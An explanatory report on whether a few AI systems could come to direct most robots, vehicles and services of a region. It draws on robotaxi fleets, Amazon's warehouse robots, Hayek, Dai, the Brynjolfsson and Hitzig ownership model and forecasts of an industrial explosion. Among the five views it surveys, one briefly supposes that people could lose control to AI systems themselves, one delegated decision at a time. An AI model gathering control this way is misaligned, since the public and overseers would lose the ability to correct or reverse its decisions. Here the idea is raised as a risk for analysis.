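# A few AI systems running the robots and services of whole regions: economic power, competition and governance

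## What the scenario is and how far machines are centrally run today

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a vehicle, robot arm, drone or humanoid robot. Companies already use it to run driverless taxis and, on a much smaller scale, to guide visitors around theme parks. Many of these machines work in fleets, which are sets of machines that run the same software and take instructions from one operator. The operator is the company or public body that decides what the fleet does, whether or not it owns the machines.

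In the scenario, a small number of AI systems come to direct most of the robots, vehicles and physical services of a city, a country or the world. Whoever directs those systems then controls much of the economy, because deliveries, harvests, building work and repairs all depend on the systems' instructions. Nothing like this exists today. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has fewer than 5,000 driverless cars, and the five million industrial robots in the world's factories are used by many separate manufacturers.

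Those two figures describe very different machines. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe embodied AI as the overlap between classical robots, many of which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents such as chatbots, which reason but have no body. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device. Still, a welding arm that repeats one programmed movement cannot take a new order from a distant AI system the way a robotaxi can, so a count of robots is a poor guide to how many machines anyone could direct from one place.

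### What counts as one AI system

A thousand machines might form "one system" because they run the same model weights, because the same dispatcher gives them their tasks, or because the same operator decides what they do. Machines that share one of these often share the others, but they don't have to.

A robot model is a trained neural network that turns what a robot senses, and the instruction it receives, into movements. Its weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever copies them copies the network's abilities. Two machines with identical weights will tend to make the same mistakes, but they may not be under common control. Perlo and colleagues mention open-source resources from the companies Physical Intelligence and Unitree. A farm in Brazil and a warehouse in Poland could run the same freely downloaded model under separate management.

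The dispatcher is the software that assigns tasks, routes and charging times to a fleet's machines. One dispatcher can direct machines that run different models. Waymo's fleet mixes cars with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

For questions of power, it is best to count all copies of an AI under one operator as a single system, because the operator can retrain the model, replace the dispatcher or order every machine to stop. A regional system is one that directs most machines of at least one kind in a city, province or country. A global system does the same across many countries. A company that ran most of a city's taxis would therefore have a regional system even if it had no delivery robots.

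Shared weights also create a risk of common failure, in which one fault stops or misdirects many machines at once because they share software, links or staff. Such a failure can spread from one company to another. If five independent operators in a city all licensed the same robot model, control would be dispersed, but a single fault in the model could affect all their robots.

Central control means that one party holds the right to decide what many separate machines or sites do, even if every machine does its own computing. A supplier that licenses its model to many operators but keeps the right to update or withdraw it is harder to classify, because there are nominally many operators but the supplier could halt them all. The classification then depends more on the contract than on the software.

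### Who holds which layer

Control over a working robot has three layers. Whoever controls the robot's AI model determines how it behaves from moment to moment. Whoever runs the dispatch system and the remote staff who help machines in difficulty determines which customers get served and where idle machines wait. The machine's owner can sell it, lease it or take it out of service.

In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo and Uber split these layers between them. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays a Bloomberg estimate of more than 300 Waymo cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta, and lists both cities as served through Uber. Passengers order in Uber's app, and Uber's software assigns each trip to a Waymo car or a human driver. Waymo owns the cars and supplies the robot model and the remote help. Under the partnership announced in 2024, Uber also handles cleaning, repairs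 and the depots.

By the definition above, Waymo is the operator rather than Uber, because Waymo decides what its cars may do. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States in November 2026, and any trip Uber assigns has to keep within that limit. Waymo's position is less secure than in San Francisco, where it runs its own app, because Uber holds the customers and could send them elsewhere.

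Ownership can also be separate from the other two layers. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported in September 2026 that renting robots out as a service is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*). Tesla has talked since 2016 of letting private owners lend their cars to a taxi network that Tesla would run. Under that plan, thousands of households would own the cars while Tesla held the model and the dispatcher, so a list of owners can make control look far more dispersed than it is.

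### One robotaxi trip

When somebody in San Francisco enters a destination in Waymo's app, the request goes to the company's central servers, which hold the prices, the boundaries of the service area and the location of every free car.

Assignment is also centralized. The dispatcher decides where each free car waits and which car picks up each rider. When more riders use the service in the same streets, the nearest free car is usually closer and drives fewer empty miles. Economists call this an economy of density, a fall in the cost of each trip or task as one operator serves more customers in the same area. An economy of scale is a fall in the cost of each unit as one producer makes more, wherever the customers live. If such savings are large enough, the market becomes a natural monopoly, which a single supplier can serve at lower total cost than two or more could.

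Waymo still drives many empty miles despite its size. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses data that the company files with the state's utilities regulator. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 and carried no rider for 47.9 percent of that distance, up from 41.1 percent a quarter earlier. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, or that Waymo may have recovered clumsily from an earlier pause in freeway driving, but acknowledges that the data are insufficient to distinguish between these explanations. The share of empty miles is at best a rough measure of a dispatcher's skill, because deliberate expansion can also raise it.

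Computers in the car do the driving. They take in what its cameras, radar and laser sensors detect, predict where other road users will go, and choose how to steer and brake many times a second. A distant data centre could not do this safely, because its answers would arrive late and the mobile connection can drop. A collision in May 2026 resulted from an error on board the car. As AutoSpies describes it, a police officer waved a Waymo car to a halt at an intersection, passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle.

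When the software cannot work out how to handle a scene, such as a street half blocked by a removal van, the car sends a question to Waymo's remote staff, who look at its camera images and answer. Waymo says the staff give advice while the software on board continues to do the driving. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides. The rate per 1,000 miles was 4.9, the same as in the previous quarter. Two quarters are limited evidence, but over that period the need for human help grew in proportion to the miles driven. This help is centralized and scarce, because a limited number of people serve all the cars.

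During and after the trip, the car sends back data. Engineers search the recordings for unusual moments and use them to train and test the next version of the software, so what one car encounters can improve the others. This work is also done centrally, and a single private car has no equivalent.

Finally, Waymo updates its cars' software over the air. It began sending out its fix for the hand-signal problem in mid-September 2026, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the formal recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. A second recall, filed the same day, concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no finished remedy for that fault. California had already barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company then withdrew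 them from freeways nationwide. Restricting what every car could do was much quicker than repairing the software, which took weeks.

An update that reaches every car may still not fix the fault. By November 2025, Waymo had updated its whole fleet to keep cars from driving past stopped school buses. A year later, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

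Of these steps, only the driving happens in the car, so a car that loses its connection can still brake and pull over on its own, but it cannot find its next passenger. The operator also has control over the driving, because it wrote the software and can withdraw permission to use it.

### How many machines there are, and who directs them

Waymo's 4,488 cars are the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. On 1 September 2026 the company offered commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, according to estimates relayed by Herger. In California it completed 1,528,823 rides in September, about 51,000 a day. This is a substantial taxi business in a few cities, but Waymo's cars make up only about one in 60,000 of the country's roughly 280 million registered vehicles.

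Waymo wants to expand its fleet to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to people familiar with the plans. The news site Semafor cited them, and Stumpf (2026) relays its report in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The first target looks doubtful because, based on the recall filing of 19 November, the company was still about 3,500 cars short with six weeks left.

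Waymo's main counterpart in China is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results, Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026, including those where it was only testing, and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California, about 54 million kilometres, exceed Apollo Go's worldwide total if both companies count driving without passengers in the same way, which is uncertain. Baidu also doubled its fleet in Dubai during the quarter. It continued road tests in London with Uber and Lyft, so the split between driving software and customer app is not limited to Texas and Georgia.

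Tesla and Amazon's Zoox entered the American market later. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 and Zoox in Las Vegas that September, both with far fewer cars than Waymo had at the time.

Amazon's warehouse robots are a much larger example of central control than any robotaxi fleet. In the middle of 2025 Amazon announced that it had put its millionth robot to work, across more than 300 sites, and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements on the warehouse floor. Amazon's own forecast was that DeepFleet would cut the robots' travel time by 10 percent, a modest gain. The company has the right to decide what all of these robots do, but they work in buildings closed to the public, on goods that belong to Amazon and its sellers. Robots in different buildings never have to make way for each other, so their minute-by-minute traffic only has to be managed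 within each warehouse.

Humanoid robots attract more attention than their numbers justify. The research firm Counterpoint put worldwide shipments at over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counts depend heavily on definition. The International Federation of Robotics found only about 7,000 sales in 2025, but it included only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excluded those meant for research or entertainment. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide. For the same period, its rival IDC attributed more than 19,000 to China alone, or 77.9 percent of the world's shipments, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That share implies a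 world total above 24,000.

Five makers accounted for 85 percent of third-quarter humanoid robot shipments in Counterpoint's data, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). This concentration of sales does not amount to central control, because selling a robot to a university, for example, does not give the maker the right to decide what the robot does. The lead among makers is also unsettled. The Chinese company Agibot had over 43 percent of shipments in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), but 28.8 percent in the third quarter.

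Few of these robots do much work yet. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies bought many of the 2025 models to gather training data, and that carmakers typically tried out a few at a time, sometimes dozens. The International Federation of Robotics adds that current models often need a human to operate them remotely. Counterpoint found that use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage in late 2026, and that most of the growth came from robots that greet and guide the public. The biggest deployment it describes, Agibot's at the Chimelong theme parks in China, should reach about 1,000 machines by the end of the year.

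*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics in September 2026, reports that five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9 percent in a year and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, which is steady rather than explosive growth. These machines are the furthest from the scenario, because each manufacturer sets its own robots to its own task. Making them part of a regional system would take new software, new connections and, above all, owners willing to hand over the decisions.

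### Where the idea comes from

The idea that one mind might run an economy goes back at least to the planning debate of the 1920s to 1940s, in which economists disputed whether a central authority could gather and use the knowledge that market prices carry. The debate returned in a new form in 2019, when the writer Wei Dai argued that AGI would remove much of what makes large firms hard to manage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the cognitive work people do.

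Since 2025, researchers have also examined how concentrated control over AI would affect everyone else. Perlo and colleagues list power concentration among the economic risks of embodied AI. They argue that employers who own capable robots need workers less and so have less reason to listen to them, while customers come to depend on the owners for goods and services. They are reasoning from incentives, since no economy yet relies on such machines. The effects on workers and customers are separate, so a law that protected customers might do nothing for workers.

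Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets a stricter test. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A regional system meets the first condition at most. If Waymo ran every taxi in Phoenix, residents could still drive themselves, vote, and ask the state to revoke its permit.

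The other two conditions become more likely to be met as alternatives disappear. The routes to entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs describe include dependence on systems that a society can no longer do without, and "human redundancy", in which people lose the leverage they had when others needed their labour. A city that had sold its buses and let its drivers' skills lapse would be less able to revoke anything.

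People who think about where this leads hold five broad views. The first is that AI will make coordination so easy that the old reasons for leaving decisions to many separate firms no longer apply, and control will gradually centralise. The second is that once robots can build the factories that make more robots, physical output will grow ever faster, in an industrial explosion that lets an early leader pull away from everyone else. The third disputes both, holding that control will stay dispersed because rivals will imitate, customers will switch and suppliers will sell to everyone. The fourth is that concentration would be welcome, because a few operators who must answer to the public would serve it better than many that nobody can supervise. The fifth is that the contest between owners is secondary, because people could lose control to the AI systems themselves, one delegated decision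 at a time, whoever owns the machines.

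## The case that cheap coordination leads to central control

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planner with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. A planning board would set prices and production targets, and producers and consumers would respond to them. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could ever have enough information. The case that AI will centralise control rests largely on the claim that Hayek's objection is becoming outdated.

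Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, conceded that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of a country's resources would be a problem of pure logic, and that a panel of experts might command most scientific knowledge. His objection concerned knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts change daily and are lost in official statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who can use prices to fit his choices with everyone else's. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why.

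Part of this knowledge now routinely reaches a central computer. Waymo's live record of its free cars is close to the knowledge of where the half-empty steamers are. But it covers only Waymo's own cars, and a hotel porter who can see that a wedding party is about to end still has information that the dispatcher lacks.

### Copies that share an aim

Large organisations are held back by their members' conflicting goals as well as by missing knowledge. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, treats these conflicts as the main reason companies stop growing. Many industries have large economies of scale, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Employees hide their mistakes, owners pay auditors to find them, and departments that compete for budgets keep information from one another. At some size these costs cancel the savings from being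 bigger.

If all the workers in a company were copies of one AGI, each trying to do what the chief executive wants, one copy could ask another for a fact and trust the answer. Dai claims that almost all the costs that come from differing aims would vanish, and that such companies could grow far larger than any today.

Mergers between monopolies would also become worthwhile. If one company has a monopoly on batteries and another on delivery robots, the battery maker charges more than its batteries cost to make, and the robot maker then adds a margin of its own. A merged company could supply itself with batteries at cost and so make more robots. Human firms gain from such mergers too, but the merged firm is harder to manage. Copies of one AGI would not have that difficulty, so Dai sees no reason, considering output alone, why they should not run everything.

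Dai then argues that some governments may foresee this advantage, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI that answers to a supreme leader or a small, close-knit group. Countries that refused would fall behind unless they had some other advantage. This is a prediction about systems that nobody has built. Even if it is right, a single global system would emerge only if one country had better AI than the rest or was the only one willing to reorganise. If several countries had equally capable AI and all took the same step, each would have central control at home, but none would necessarily dominate the others.

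Rohin Shah, who was preparing a newsletter item on the post, raised several objections in the comments. In his experience of large companies, his goals had not conflicted with the company's, but the plan was too big and complicated for him to follow. Copies with identical aims might have the same difficulty. Dai replied that each division could work like a separate company, with a chief executive stepping in only where coordination is worthwhile, an arrangement he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Most information could then stay where it arose. Shah came to think that differing aims are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written, without explaining why, that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly.

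Shah and Dai also disagreed about the law. Shah expected the institutions that already restrain companies to keep doing so, which would make government the likelier route to central control. Dai thought those institutions exist partly because countries compete with each other and overgrown firms are inefficient today. If such firms became efficient, he thought, the same competition would push countries to allow them. Shah doubted that competition eliminates less efficient countries, except in war. Dai himself noted, as a reason for caution, that many Western intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that Soviet planning would outperform markets.

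### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, combine knowledge and incentives in one formal model. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a café chain with two branches. Each manager works with one physical asset, such as a branch and its ovens. The model compares total output when the managers own these assets with total output when headquarters owns both.

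Ownership here means the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. In this sense, the owner of a robot fleet is its operator, no matter who holds legal title to the machines.

Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything that will matter. No clause can oblige a café manager to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She has to make that effort first and bargain over the proceeds afterwards, so she works harder if she expects to keep more of them. Her share depends on what she could earn if the bargaining failed. She could earn more if she owned the branch, because she could keep running it without headquarters.

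Two numbers describe the technology. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which an extra unit of effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both sites together instead of one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a practical reason why λ might be large. To keep one another informed directly, 100 sites would need 9,900 one-way links, but through a central hub they need only 100. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she can realise without headquarters. It is 0 for a branch that is useless on its own and 1 for one that loses nothing by leaving.

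The parties split the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which they might join. The managers cannot team up without headquarters. Under this rule, a manager who makes an extra unit of effort receives:

- one third of what it adds when all three parties work together
- one sixth of what it adds when she and headquarters work without the other manager
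- half of what it adds when she works alone

All three parties working together have the same assets whoever owns them, so that part of her reward drops out of the comparison. Let v be the value that her extra effort adds when she and headquarters run her site. If headquarters owns both sites, it brings the second one to the partnership as well, and she receives λv/6. She would get nothing alone. If she owns her site, she receives v/6 from working with headquarters and αv/2 because she could manage without it. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

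λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or equivalently **λ > 1 + 3α**.

Headquarters' incentive to invest is at least as strong when it owns everything, so a λ above this threshold is enough to make central ownership more productive. Central ownership can also be more productive below the threshold if headquarters' investments matter much more than the managers'. When α is 0, any gain from coordination passes the threshold. To pass it when α is 0.2, coordination must make effort at least 60 percent more productive, and when α is 0.5, two and a half times as productive.

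### Knowledge that can move

The model so far assumes that headquarters can use any site it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add Hayek's idea of local knowledge by treating each manager's knowledge as a second asset, without which her site produces nothing. If she cannot transfer this knowledge, a headquarters that owns both sites but works with only one manager still has only one usable site. Her reward under central ownership then loses the multiplier and falls to v/6, while owning her site would still bring her v/6 + αv/2. Headquarters has the same incentives in either case, so local ownership produces more however large λ is.

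AI can reverse this result by making the knowledge transferable, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this can happen. Software digitises records that people once had to look up on site. Models learn from recordings of skilled work, including the data that driverless fleets send back. Models also find patterns that no person knew, for instance in payment fraud. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now see this in the sales data. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the site, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

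That makes central ownership possible, but not necessarily better. Slides that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson presented in September 2025 describe a simpler version with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. In that version, when the entrepreneur's knowledge is transferable, the better owner is whichever party's investments add more, which could still be the entrepreneur.

Dai's argument would further strengthen the case for central control. Local ownership helps in this model because a manager works harder when she has something to fall back on. A copy of an AI that already shared headquarters' aim would not need that incentive, so local ownership would lose its main advantage and even a small gain from coordination would favour central control. This holds only if the copies really share the aim. Shah pointed out that an economy of specialised AI services, each trained for its own task, would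 probably have the same conflicts of interest that people have.

### How many sites one headquarters can handle

Even a headquarters with access to every fact may be unable to think about them all in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N sites and let headquarters process at most K of them. Coordination raises output only at the sites it processes. If all the managers are alike, central ownership of all N sites is more productive whenever

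**λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))**.

With two sites and K = 2, this is the earlier threshold of 1 + 3α. With 100 sites it gives the following values.

| Sites headquarters can process (K), out of 100 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.82 | 7.26 |
| 50 | 2.41 | 3.63 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.82 |

When α is 0.2 and K rises from 50 to 100, the required multiplier falls from about 2.41 to about 1.20, so a gain from coordination between those two values, which was too small before, is now enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can process the equivalent of hundreds of pages or more at once, respond faster and retrieve information from large databases.

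The penalty for a low K is large partly because the comparison is between owning all the sites and owning none. The manager of a site that headquarters owns but cannot process loses her independence and gets no coordination in return. A real company that could handle 50 branches would probably own those and leave the rest to franchisees. The slides describe this more gradual path, with more of the sites' knowledge moving to the centre as K rises.

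K may not be what limits centralisation in robot fleets. Waymo's dispatcher already handles every car in its fleet, and ordinary computers were scheduling whole retail chains decades ago. Where K already equals N, better AI cannot lower the threshold by raising K, but it can still raise λ by finding better plans, or α by making each site more capable on its own.

The economist Avi Goldfarb would expect α to rise. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published response to the model, he observes that in a franchise much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in a manual. AI could spread headquarters' skills, letting a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. In a network of 100 sites that headquarters could already process in full, a rise in α from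 0.2 to 0.8 would increase the required λ from 1.20 to 1.82. But if K doubled from 50 to 100 while α made the same rise, the required λ would fall from 2.41 to 1.82.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow out from the centre as well as into it, but argue that central control prevails where sites depend heavily on one another. With robots, much depends on who may copy the model that runs them. A farm that can download the model freely has a high α, because its machines keep working if it leaves the supplier. If its robots stop when a licence lapses, its α is near zero, even if it has paid for the robots.

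The model also has only one headquarters, so it does not distinguish a market with one large chain from a market with four. Suppose there are 100 sites, α is 0.2, and any headquarters can process all the sites it owns. A single chain of 100 needs a λ of at least 1.20, while four separate chains of 25 need about 1.22 each. The difference is small because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that λ is the same however many sites headquarters coordinates, a simplification they acknowledge. The model therefore gives a good reason to coordinate some sites but almost none to merge the last few chains into one. A regional system needs gains that keep growing with the network, and cost studies would have to establish whether fleets have such gains.

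### Cookies, Walmart and market shares

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence includes the case of Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a computer system in the shops to tell each one, based on forecasts of customer traffic, when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The founder, Debbi Fields, said the company had taken decision-making away from the shops and that managers were there to carry out the plan.

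The company's later history is less clear-cut. It owned all 350 of its shops in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. Smith (2004), in *Mrs. Fields' Cookies*, dates the start of franchising to 1990, and by March 1993 franchisees had 380 of the 780 shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Forever Chipper*. A month earlier, the company had agreed to give its lenders nearly 80 percent of the business in return for $46 million of debt relief, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993).

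Heavy debt and a recession caused much of the trouble, so this doesn't prove that the computer system failed. Franchisees may also have kept following the system's instructions. But the model is about ownership, and the company was transferring ownership of its shops to franchisees within a few years of centralising daily decisions.

Walmart fits the argument better. From 1987 it connected its shops to headquarters by satellite, so managers there could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating restocking orders for individual shops and sharing live data with suppliers. Central staff decided what each shop would stock and how much of it. Walmart kept growing under this arrangement, which shows that a very large company can gather a good deal of the local knowledge Hayek described, at least about recent sales.

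Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give figures for whole industries. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Across American private industry, the top four firms' share has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. They also cite research in which firms that invest heavily in information technology grow much more in sales than in staff.

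These trends began long before today's AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends need not predict the effect of more powerful systems. Causation could also run the other way, since large companies have more reason to buy expensive software. National market shares also don't show how much choice a shopper has. Research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new places, and a chain that opens in a new town raises its national share even if it gives that town an extra shop.

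The argument's only example of AI running a business is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small shop in 2025. The shop lost money, and the model made some absurdly bad choices. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even success at one small shop would be weak evidence that AI could coordinate hundreds.

### Where decisions could stay local

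Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions dispersed, including the advantages people still have in some physical skills, in reading faces and voices, and in rare situations with little data. They reply that these advantages shrink as AI improves, and that the volume they were writing for assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work. Given that premise, their argument applies fully only once such AI exists.

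Rare situations do not necessarily favour local control. Waymo's remote staff supply human judgement from a central position. A police officer at the scene may understand the street far better but have no authority over the car.

The Cosmos Institute argues in *AI won't fix central planning* that local knowledge is more than data awaiting collection. For example, a bank manager may sense in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. A recording would capture only what somebody had already decided to measure, and the manager's judgement also depends on her own stake in the outcome. The Institute concedes that driving once looked like this kind of skill and that driverless cars now do it well, but says that driving happens in a narrow, physical setting while markets are full of human intentions. If so, the objection applies much less to robots' work, such as moving a pallet, than to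 decisions such as whether a borrower deserves more time.

The institute's other objection, that some knowledge does not exist until competitors try things, is harder to answer. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 even though its own market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and people discovered they wanted one only when they could buy it. A single AI could run its own experiments, but if it also controlled every factory, people whose ideas it rejected would have no way to build them. Shah raised a related worry that Hanson's divisions might lack outside rivals whose success or failure would show what works. Dai thought separate accounts for each division would reveal the losers. They would reveal a division that loses money, but a division with a monopoly can be wasteful and still make a profit.

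The AI company Thinking Machines has also sided with Hayek. DBx (2026), on the blog Cafe Hayek, relays a Wall Street Journal report in which the company describes productive knowledge as tacit, local and fleeting, and says that gathering it for one central intelligence would run into the same difficulty that planners faced.

Distance puts a physical limit on central control. A rover on Mars has to make decisions on its own because signals to and from Earth take minutes, and so does any machine that must react faster than a signal can reach it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count this as a reason to distribute decision rights even in an economy run entirely by AI. For fleets, it is mainly a reason to distribute computing, since Waymo's cars brake on their own while Waymo still controls them.

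Contracts between AI agents would also be incomplete. No agreement could cover every contingency, and each agent might need the right to act when something unforeseen happened. Against this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which one capable AI agent often did as well as or better than a team of them. Those studies measured performance on research and problem-solving tasks, so they offer little evidence about whether one company should own a country's tractors.

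Finally, the law can forbid arrangements that would be more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent companies from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard these limits as real but more political than economic. They accept that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, so the move towards central control may not be smooth, but they expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

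### More output for whom

All of these results concern the joint surplus of headquarters and its managers, and the model does not include customers. Two neighbouring cafés under one owner can earn more by sharing a baker, which saves resources, or by no longer undercutting each other's prices, which only moves money from customers to the owner. Either change would be represented in the model by a higher λ. So even if central ownership raises the surplus of the businesses involved, the public may not gain.

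Dai's argument has a similar gap. Copies of one AI could tell each other the truth about costs, but human customers would still have reason to hide how much they would pay. Dai uses this problem to explain why monopolies are inefficient. A monopolist that cannot tell buyers apart sets one high price, so some worthwhile sales never happen. An AI that could infer what each buyer would pay might avoid those lost sales by charging each buyer almost that amount. Output would rise, but customers would keep almost none of the benefit.

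The managers can also lose. In the model, the parties choose the ownership arrangement together to maximise what they can share. A manager who gives up her branch also gives up her fallback, and the condition on λ does not ensure that anyone compensates her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say one advantage of the hub is that it can enforce agreements by shutting a manager out of the whole network, but the same threat would let it impose worse terms. If one operator ran a city's delivery robots, a shop that lost access might have no other way to reach its customers.

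Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not recommend central control. They warn that concentrated firms can lobby more effectively and that AI companies may also control much of the information voters see. People who expect little say at work may invest less in their own education, which could weaken democracy over time. Brynjolfsson has called the risk of extreme economic and political concentration on the current path "very real", in an email quoted in a newspaper column and reproduced in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026). In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), Acemoglu also grants that AI could in theory make planning work, but argues that even benign centralisation would have economic and political drawbacks.

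## The case that robots building robots let a leader pull away

Easy coordination would let one party direct existing machines, but an operator could also come to control an economy by building most of its machines. If robots could build the factories that make more robots, whoever started first might end up with more robots than everyone else combined, without merging with rivals or taking anything from them.

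Factories need workers, so they don't multiply like this today. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that building more machines is of little use when nobody is free to operate them. The United States therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Robots that could do all physical work would remove that limit. Output could go into making more robots, which would raise output again.

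*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast this loop could run. Davidson and Hadshar published it through the research organisation Forethought as a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect the industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model soon after training it, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots even if it had a perfect design.

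### From directed workers to robot factories

In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so an AI system could advise them from moment to moment, find improvements for whole factories and adjust large projects as conditions change. This would extend the Mrs. Fields system from cookie shops to building sites and steelworks.

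Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. They multiply three rough figures. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker in the same firm, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the number of people in manual work. The product is 12, which they round down. Some of these gains probably overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they hire and train good workers. The last doubling also depends on millions of former office workers finding enough tools, vehicles and sites to work with.

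In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Machines spread over many factories would make parts for other machines, and together they could produce everything needed for more factories and robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long such a system would take to double for the first time.

One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value were new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because AI might make the factories two to four times as productive.

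The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice the pace of an average labourer, would do work worth about $240,000 a year at American wages. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But today's price is for robots built in existing factories, and building new factories within weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would do the engineering and office work that adds to a robot's price today. They put less weight on this method. Another weakness is that a job paying $40,000 today would pay much less once millions of robots competed for it.

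*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that returns this high would attract outside investors, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would allow, until the market was saturated.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time at "on the order of a year" in their main text, but conclude with "a few years" in their appendix. Either would be much faster than the last doubling of the world's robots, which took six years by their count. Newer figures from the International Federation of Robotics imply a pace similar to that last doubling.

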